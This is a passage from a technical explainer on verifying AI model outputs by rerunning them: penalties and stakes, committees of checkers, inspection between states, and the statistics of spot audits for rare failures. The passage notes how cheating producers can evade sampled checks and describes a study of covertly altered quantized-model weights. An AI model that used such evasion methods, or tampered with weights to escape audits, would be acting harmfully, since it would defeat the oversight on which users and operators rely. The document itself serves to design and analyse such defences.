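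| Share of answers that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Penalty needed at 1 million answers | Penalty needed at 10 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 3,900g | 39,000g |
| 1% | 95% | 10,500g | 105,000g |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 100,000g | 1,000,000g |

A single fixed penalty can also encourage cheating on a larger scale. With a million answers, a penalty of 5,000g makes falsifying 0.1% of them unprofitable, but falsifying 1% is still profitable. The penalty therefore has to grow with the amount of cheating. The loss of a customer's business may also work as a penalty, because that business is usually worth more when the customer sends more requests.

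The producer must not learn when the auditor has run out of checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the other side can count. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use over two days, and a violator who is caught loses as much as an undetected violation would gain. The inspector's best plan is to visit on the first day with probability one third, and otherwise on the second. If the inspector commits to this plan, the other side obeys the rules while the visit is unused, but can cheat safely on the second day if the visit was on the first. An auditor avoids this problem by drawing the sample after the producer has committed to the whole period's record.

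Avenhaus and colleagues call it leadership when an inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Without such a commitment, some cheating continues in the ticket example, because inspectors who never caught anyone would have no financial reason to keep checking. The share of passengers who dodge the fare settles at the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check cost €1 and the fine were €40, 2.5% of passengers would travel without a ticket.

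### EigenAI's deposits and disputes

EigenAI attaches financial penalties to reruns that must match exactly. Each operator, the company or person running the model, puts down a deposit called a stake through EigenLayer, a system built on the Ethereum blockchain. A dispute then works as follows:

1. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer, with a signed receipt.
2. During the dispute period, anyone can ask a few randomly chosen checkers for a "light audit". The checkers rerun the request, but they can't impose a penalty.
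3. If the results differ, or someone disputes the answer for another reason, that person can file a full challenge. The system then draws a committee of checkers, giving those with larger stakes a greater chance of selection.
4. Each member decrypts the request inside protected hardware, reruns it, and votes on whether the two answers are identical.
5. If at least two-thirds vote that they are, the answer stands. Otherwise, the operator loses its stake, and the answer that most of the committee got replaces the original.

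The challenger and the committee each receive part of the forfeited stake, which gives people a reason to look for false answers. The two-thirds rule makes it hard to approve a false answer, but it also lets slightly more than a third of the committee cause an honest operator to lose its stake. Alves and colleagues assume that checkers holding at least two-thirds of the total stake are honest.

The paper's condition for deterrence is (1 − r)G − rS < 0, where G is the gain from a false answer, S is the lost stake and r is the chance of a challenge. This is the earlier rule with F = G + S, because an operator who is caught loses the gain as well as the stake. Cheating is unprofitable when r exceeds G/(G + S). A diagram in the paper gives the threshold as G/S, which is only slightly higher when the stake is much larger than the gain. The paper doesn't fix r, which depends on how often people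 request audits and on a frequency that the system's governance process sets.

It is also unclear how much of this process is in use. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* describes EigenAI as live. But EigenCloud's *EigenAI overview* says that in the early release, users can verify outputs only by rerunning requests on their own H100 chips, and it promises other methods later. EigenCloud launched its platform with the dispute service available only as a restricted preview.

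### Proof of sampling

Zhang and Wang, of Hyperbolic Labs, designed their proof-of-sampling scheme for networks in which anyone can earn fees by running models. The network sends a request to one randomly chosen server. With a set probability, it also sends the request to a second server, which doesn't see the first answer. If the two answers match, both servers are paid. If not, the whole network votes on who was dishonest, and the guilty server pays a penalty.

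Honesty is then each server's best choice if

r > C / ((1 − k)(R + S))

where r is the probability of a second run, C is the cost of computing an answer, R is the fee, S is the penalty, and k is the share of the network that a cheat controls. The cheat saves C by not doing the work, and loses the fee and the penalty if caught. The factor 1 − k allows for the chance that the second server belongs to the same cheat. If an answer costs 1 cent to compute, the fee is 1.2 cents and the penalty is $1, the network has to recheck more than 1.1% of requests when the cheat controls a tenth of the servers, and 2% when it controls half.

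The result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. First, Zhang and Wang assume that a dishonest server's answer never matches another server's unless the two are colluding. However, two servers that independently switch to the same smaller model and use the same seed can produce identical answers and both pass. The second assumption is that a server gains no more than the ordinary fee from undetected cheating. Deterring a server that could profit from a false answer in another way, such as by misleading a trading bot, would require a higher checking rate or a larger penalty.

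### Checks between rival states

If rival states agreed to limit AI development, they could check each other's declarations by recomputation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests rerunning a random sample of the prompts that a data centre reports. No court could reliably fine a powerful state for a false report, so the penalty would be political. If a state were caught cheating, the other side could stop cooperating and abandon the limits too.

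Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies the same deterrence rule to a state that wants to cheat without being exposed. Inspectors would need to catch such a state only once, so it would have to evade detection every time. The proposed system does the reruns on separate computers, some trusted by one side and some by the other, and the two sides compare the results.

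A mismatch doesn't show whether the state cheated, a stray particle changed a bit in memory, or the checking software made a mistake. Cankaya points out that a state could dismiss real violations as malfunctions, and that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides therefore need to test the system for false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

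Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. They could then sample more heavily at the suspect site. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it has a nuclear plant's entire stock of material measured again, which is slow and expensive. If doubts remained, inspectors could ask for more of the data behind the result, or for permission to examine the code directly. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some of its computers during the investigation. The other side could also impose a partial penalty for ambiguous findings, so that a state couldn't build up a serious violation from many small ones.

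Secrecy makes such investigations harder. *If you can't trust then verify*, a LessWrong post, describes a design in which the auditing computer reports only that an exchange complied with the treaty and that the rerun reproduced its hash. This protects the model and its users' data, but a failed check would give inspectors little to investigate. Baker and colleagues note that releasing more detail makes the findings clearer but may leak secrets.

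*Timely inspection and deterrence* considers agreements in which inspectors must detect a violation within a critical period. If inspectors caught a state only after it had secretly trained a forbidden model, the penalty might deter others, but the state would already have the model.

### Honest mistakes and limited penalties

A penalty can't deter an honest mistake, but it can give the producer a reason to prevent mistakes, for instance by testing updates or buying more reliable memory. Baker and colleagues expect the burden of a focused investigation to have this effect on states. In the ticket example, Avenhaus found that including passengers who had left their monthly pass at home did not significantly change the results. Punishing mistakes as severely as fraud may still drive away honest producers. EigenAI's light audits avoid this by carrying no penalty, but in a full challenge the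 operator loses its stake whether it cheated or had a hardware fault.

A penalty also can't deter a producer that will never have to pay it. Under Alves and colleagues' formula, a $10 million stake deters a $1 million fraud only if the chance of a check exceeds 9%. At 300 checks per million, the same stake deters only frauds of up to about $3,000. A producer that already expects to lose its whole stake risks no more money by giving further false answers.

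Requiring a deposit ensures that a penalty can be collected. Wang and colleagues' VeriLLM also holds operators' and checkers' deposits for a fixed period after they leave, so that the system can still penalise them for earlier work. If the producer can't deposit enough, the auditor has to check a larger share of outputs, or the customer has to limit how much any single output can put at risk.

### Lazy and colluding auditors

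Penalties deter cheating only if someone checks the outputs. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) examines the verifier's dilemma. If penalties deter all cheating, every output passes, so a checker can save money by reporting a pass without looking. If all checkers do this, producers can cheat without being caught. The paper proves that if checking costs something, honest work always passes, and checkers report only a pass or a fail, no payment scheme can make honesty the best choice for both the producer and the checkers.

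Rewarding checkers for finding false outputs doesn't solve this. If a check costs 1 cent and one output in a million is false, the reward has to exceed $10,000 to cover the cost of checking. A common remedy is to plant known errors that checkers can't distinguish from ordinary outputs. If 1% of outputs contain a planted error, a reward of just over $1 is enough. Proof of sampling avoids the theorem in another way, by requiring the second server to return its own answer instead of a pass or a fail.

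Planted errors are harder to use when nobody is trusted to plant them and judge the reports. Zhao and colleagues therefore also base each checker's pay on how its report compares with the others'. If the other checkers are honest, a checker does best by checking and reporting truthfully, and can't expect to profit by guessing. The scheme can work despite some collusion, but if most checkers agree to lie, a checker may earn less for a truthful report than for a false one.

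Random selection makes collusion harder, but a small committee can still contain a dishonest majority by chance. If 30 of 100 checkers are dishonest, a randomly drawn committee of five has a 16% chance of a dishonest majority. In Wang and colleagues' design, a rejected producer can appeal once to a newly drawn committee, and the payments make appealing worthwhile only for an honest producer. With the same numbers, two independently drawn committees would both have dishonest majorities about 2.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that allowing one appeal is enough to make honest voting each checker's best choice, as long as most checkers in the whole network are honest.

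If that majority is dishonest, an appeal won't help. EigenAI's last resort is for people with money in the system to split off a new version that penalises the colluding checkers. This works only if enough of them notice the false result and agree on the correct one.

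## Why spot audits say little about rare failures

If an auditor reruns 300 of a day's 1,000,000 answers and all of them match, that is good evidence against a common fault. But if only one answer in 10,000 were bad, a sample of 300 would still be clean 97% of the time.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a fraction p of all outputs are bad, the chance that n random audits find nothing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure share is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

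(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 300 audits find no bad outputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A million outputs could therefore still include about 10,000 bad ones.

| Clean audits | 95% upper limit on the failure share | Bad outputs in a million at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
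| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The 1% limit means that if 1% or more of the outputs were bad, at least 19 out of 20 samples of 300 would contain at least one bad output. It does not mean that the failure share has a 95% probability of being below 1%. The limit is also not an estimate, and the true number of bad outputs could be zero.

If n random audits find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. For 300 audits, those limits are 1% and 1.5%. If the check flags only a fraction d of bad outputs, the 95% limit rises to about 3/(n × d).

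### How long a rare fault can last

If a system gives about a million answers a day and one in 10,000 is bad, an auditor who reruns 300 answers a day needs about 100 days to have a 95% chance of catching a bad one. In that time, the system gives about 10,000 bad answers.

With V outputs a day, the same calculation for any small failure share gives

days until 95% detection ≈ 3/(n × p)

bad outputs sent by then ≈ V × p × 3/(n × p) = 3V/n

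The failure share cancels out of the second result:

| Failure share | Bad outputs a day | Days until 95% detection | Bad outputs sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A rarer fault takes longer to find, but it also produces bad outputs more slowly. To reduce the last column to 100 bad outputs, the auditor would have to rerun 30,000 answers a day, whatever the failure share.

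These figures assume that the fault lasts until the auditor finds it. According to InfoQ (2025), one of Anthropic's bugs in August 2025 affected the company's Opus models for only four days. If a four-day bug spoiled one answer in 10,000, the 1,200 audits in that time would have only an 11% chance of including a bad answer.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied the same arithmetic to flight-control computers. They considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would be too few for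 a reliable estimate.

Fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after testers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

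Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so fixing them leaves the faults that tests rarely trigger. In their data from a military-style command and control system, a 3.6-fold increase in the average time between failures took almost 12 times as much testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A provider that repairs whatever its audits find should expect the same pattern.

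Unlike a flight engineer, an auditor of AI outputs doesn't have to run tests in real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could be enough for a system that receives only one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. But an auditor still needs 3 billion clean reruns to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in a billion is bad.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but people then have to ask whether they can trust the test equipment and the method for judging the results. In a recomputation audit, that method consists of the auditor's copy of the model and the tolerance. If the auditor's copy has the same bug as the producer's, billions of matches will not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini also reject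 the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing has one fixed numerical limit for all systems. The limit depends on how much evidence people can collect about a particular system.

### What earlier evidence adds

The 3/n limit uses only the sample. A Bayesian auditor also starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the audit results.

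Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who knows nothing about a program in advance. After any period without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the program will run for another period of the same length before it fails. Audits follow a similar rule. If the auditor considers every failure share from 0 to 1 equally likely at first, then after n clean audits the chance that the next m outputs are all good is

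(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 300 clean audits, that gives a 50% chance that the next 301 outputs are all clean. The chance that all of the day's 999,700 unaudited outputs are clean is 0.03%.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also consider an observer with some confidence in the software. In their example, the observer can conclude after 1,000 hours without a failure that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours, but only if they put that chance at 46% before the test began.

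The effect of a clean audit depends on which fault the auditor has in mind. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that a service has no fault and gives the other 10% to a fault that spoils one answer in 10,000. After 300 clean audits, the probability of no fault is

0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.97) = 90.3%

If the suspected fault spoiled 1% of answers instead, the same audits would raise the probability that it is absent from 90% to 99.5%. Reaching 99% for the rarer fault would take about 24,000 clean audits, or 80 days.

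The initial 90% needs its own justification, such as tests before release or a record of sound releases. A short record of success supports less confidence than people may expect. Under the same assumption of initial ignorance, the chance that the next attempt will succeed after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten sound updates out of ten, the chance of a faulty eleventh would still be 1 in 12.

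An auditor may have good evidence for part of a prior and none for the rest. For such cases, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider every prior that fits the evidence and use the one that gives the worst result. Suppose an auditor has grounds to be 90% sure that no more than one answer in 100,000 is bad, but no idea how bad the service might be otherwise. Before any audits, the chance that the next 1,000 answers are all good could be as low as 89%. After 300 clean audits, their formula gives a worst case of 94%. An auditor with no prior evidence would put the chance at only 23% after the same audits, so most of the 94% comes from the prior evidence.

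In that worst case, the remaining doubt centres on a failure rate of about 0.15%. At that rate, a sample of 300 answers would contain no failures 63% of the time, but the next 1,000 answers would probably include at least one. Salako and Muhammad also caution that these calculations assume failures are independent, and cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

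### A few altered blocks in a model file

An attacker can keep errors rare. In their October 2026 study of quantized models, Liu and Tsai consider a third party that converts a published model into a smaller file and secretly changes some of the weights. The file holds N blocks of 256 weights. If the attacker alters m blocks and the auditor recomputes k blocks chosen at random, the probability of detection lies between 1 − e^(−km/N) and km/N. To keep this probability constant, the auditor has to increase k in proportion to N/m. If only one block is altered, the auditor has to recompute 95% of the file for a 95% chance of detecting the change.

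In one of Liu and Tsai's attacks, they changed numbers in a single row of the table that represents the model's vocabulary, and a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A row in that model has 1,536 weights, which fill six of the file's roughly six million blocks. An auditor would have to recompute 39% of the file to have a 95% chance of checking at least one of those six.

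Sampling also saves less work than it seems to. The auditor must confirm that the original weights behind each sampled block are genuine, which with an ordinary hash requires downloading the whole original model. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend rebuilding the entire file whenever an exact rebuild is possible. Any altered weight then changes the hash, and one published rebuild can serve everyone who uses the file.

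Few publishers record enough for this. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files, and none recorded the software environment used for the conversion. After working out two missing settings, they rebuilt seven of eight test files exactly on a common type of processor. They also found that one compiler setting made different machines produce identical files, with no measurable loss of quality in their test.

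A full rebuild is practical because the file doesn't change after the publisher releases it. A service that produces a million new answers a day would need a million reruns every day.

### Estimating calibration error

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) sums up another result about rare errors as "better models are harder to audit". Its theorems concern the narrower task of estimating a model's calibration error, which is the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

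To measure this gap, an evaluator needs examples with known right answers. Let m be the number of examples, ε the fraction that the model gets wrong, and L a limit on how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. Wang proves that, in the worst case, even the best method has an error of about

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

apart from a logarithmic factor that the proof leaves open. Estimating the calibration error to within δ therefore takes about Lε/δ³ examples. An estimate within one percentage point is of little use for a model that is wrong only 0.1% of the time, so δ has to shrink along with ε. The number of examples then grows in proportion to 1/ε². With L set to 1 and constant factors ignored, a model that is wrong 1% of the time needs about 10,000 examples, and one that is wrong 0.1% of the time needs about a million.

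On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions, the formula gives an error of about 2.2 percentage points for a model that gets 15% of the questions wrong. The corresponding error for accuracy is only about 0.6 points, so two models can differ clearly in accuracy even if nobody can tell which is better calibrated.

An evaluator can reduce the estimation error to about √(ε/m) by choosing which confidence levels to test. But if the sample is so small that it probably contains no errors, no method can detect a calibration error as large as ε. Wang puts this threshold at roughly m × ε = 1.

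The threshold resembles the rule for spot audits, which need a sample expected to contain three bad outputs for a 95% chance of catching at least one. The growth with 1/ε² doesn't apply to a recomputation audit without false alarms, because such an audit counts mismatches and doesn't estimate calibration. Recomputation also can't supply the examples that Wang's problem requires, since a match doesn't show whether an answer is right.

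### Clusters, unusual inputs and updates

The 3/n limit requires the auditor to sample uniformly at random from all outputs. A more convenient sample can be much less likely to include a failure. Suppose a provider has 100 servers, one of which gives only bad answers, so that 1% of all answers are bad. A uniform sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one bad answer. If the auditor instead picks three servers at random and reruns 100 answers from each, the chance is only 3%.

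Hardware faults can produce such clusters. A damaged chip may return wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics chip produced errors that tended to follow the groups of threads the chip runs together. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults during training, describes permanent defects that cause errors only sometimes, depending on the workload, temperature or voltage. A chip with such a defect could pass a test when cool and then fail under load.

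Suppose one chip in 1,000 corrupts a tenth of its answers. Then 0.01% of all answers are bad, and uniform sampling takes the usual 100 days to reach 95% detection. Clustering helps after the auditor finds the first bad answer, because rerunning 29 other answers from the same chip gives a 95% chance of finding a second.

Failures can also cluster by customer. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic found that some users had many problems while others saw normal performance. An auditor posing as a single customer could easily be one of the unaffected users.

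Other failures occur only with unusual inputs. Suppose 0.5% of requests contain very long documents, and the service gets a fifth of those wrong. These failures make up 0.1% of all answers, and 300 uniform audits have a 26% chance of finding one. If the auditor samples only the long documents, 14 audits give a 96% chance. Knowing where to look is hard, particularly because software can fail on odd combinations of events that no one has thought to treat as a group. A sample from the record also can't contain a failure if nobody has yet sent the input that causes it.

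Auditors can search for groups that perform worse than the required standard by letting each result guide the next draw. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this, because an auditor who can keep looking and stop at any time will eventually find a pattern by chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that allow this kind of search. In the simplest version, the auditor starts with a score of 1. After each result, the auditor multiplies the score by the probability of that result if the group performs worse than the standard, divided by its probability if the group just meets the standard.

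Suppose the standard is 90% good answers and the auditor suspects a rate of 70%. Each bad answer multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each good one by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. When the score reaches 20, the auditor can report that some group falls below the standard, with at most a 5% risk of error. Three bad answers in a row are enough, as are four among nine. In some of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

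Passing such an audit is weaker evidence. The result cannot show what share of all outputs fail, because the auditor deliberately chose difficult cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass does not show that every group above a chosen size meets the standard unless the auditor's strategy is sure to find a failing group eventually. Even with such a strategy, failures could remain in smaller groups.

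An update can make earlier audits irrelevant. Anthropic traces two of its three bugs to deployments on 25 and 26 August. If a provider updates its service every week, the auditor's daily reruns add up to only 2,100 per version. A week with no failures then puts an upper limit of 0.14% on that version's rate of bad answers, or about 1,400 in a million, however many clean weeks came before it.

Even if an update leaves most of the service unchanged, it is unclear how much the audits from earlier weeks should count as evidence about the new version. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that combining tests of a new system with a long record from an old one is intuitively appealing, and they describe statistical models that treat the two as similar. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. When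 an update is meant to change only the serving software, the provider can rerun old requests on the new version before releasing it. If the serving system is deterministic, any difference in the outputs needs an explanation.

### Catching more of the rare failures

A test that takes little compute and runs on every output can find more failures than an excellent check on a small sample. If 100 of a million daily answers are bad, 300 perfect reruns a day find an average of 0.03 bad answers. A test that catches only 1% of bad answers but runs on every answer finds an average of one a day, and has a 95% chance of finding at least one within three days.

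Such a test would have suited Anthropic's bug that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, because a short program can look for unexpected characters. It would also have flagged some translations that users had asked for. If the test wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the auditor has about 1,000 false alarms a day, which recomputation can sort out. However, somebody has to anticipate the fault. A test for unexpected characters would not have caught the requests that went to the wrong servers.

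The producer can check every output that could do serious harm. If 1,000 of the million daily outputs authorise large payments, checking them all takes 1,000 reruns, and the auditor no longer has to rely on a sample happening to include a bad one. The producer and auditor need to define a large payment in advance, and the auditor should still sample the other outputs in case some belong in the high-stakes class. Even a full check can miss a bad payment if recomputation cannot detect what is wrong with it.

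Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple systems because these are easier to evaluate. They also suggest designing the surroundings so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time told assessors never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other protection. Similarly, an AI agent's payments could be required to go through a separate program that enforces a spending limit. If one in 10,000 of the agent's attempted payments is harmful and the limit fails to stop one in 1,000 of those, one in 10 million attempts results in a harmful payment. This assumes that the failures are independent, but Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

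When checking every output in the high-stakes class is impractical, the auditor can sample that class more heavily. Suppose 10,000 of the million daily outputs are payments, and ten are wrong. A uniform daily sample of 300 contains about three payments, so the auditor needs about 1,000 days for a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. If the auditor uses 200 of the 300 reruns on payments, the wait falls to 15 days, and the number of wrong payments made by then falls from 10,000 to 150. Faults in the other outputs then take about three times as long to find.

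Weighting by harm is harder for a producer to manipulate than weighting by suspicious-looking figures, as long as someone else can confirm what each output was for. Auditors may still need signs of risk when each check takes a lot of human time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that AI developers regularly check whether their staff understand research done by AI systems. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits every three months would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the chance would be 16%. The paper therefore also proposes using signs of risk, such as evidence that no person reviewed the work, while keeping some audits random so the developer can track trends.

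Error-spreading codes make a single wrong value in a long record easier to detect. One such code treats 1,000 numbers as points on a curve, a polynomial of degree less than 1,000, and extends the record to 10,000 points on the same curve. Two different curves of this kind share at most 999 points, so if even one of the original numbers is wrong, at least 9,001 of the 10,000 points are wrong. Comparing two random points with their correct values then has a 99% chance of exposing the error, compared with 0.2% for two random numbers from the original 1,000. Ateniese and colleagues combine spot checks with error-correcting codes in this way to protect stored files against small amounts of damage.

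The encoding of a computation has to cover the intermediate steps and let an auditor check that each step follows from the one before. If it covers only the final result, a producer can compute a wrong answer and encode it consistently. Full cryptographic proofs cover every step. Sampled Layerwise Proofs leave most steps unproved, so each audit has only a 1.9% chance of finding a single bad chunk. A full proof removes that gap, but it takes many times as much computation as running the model, and it covers only the answers that the producer proves.
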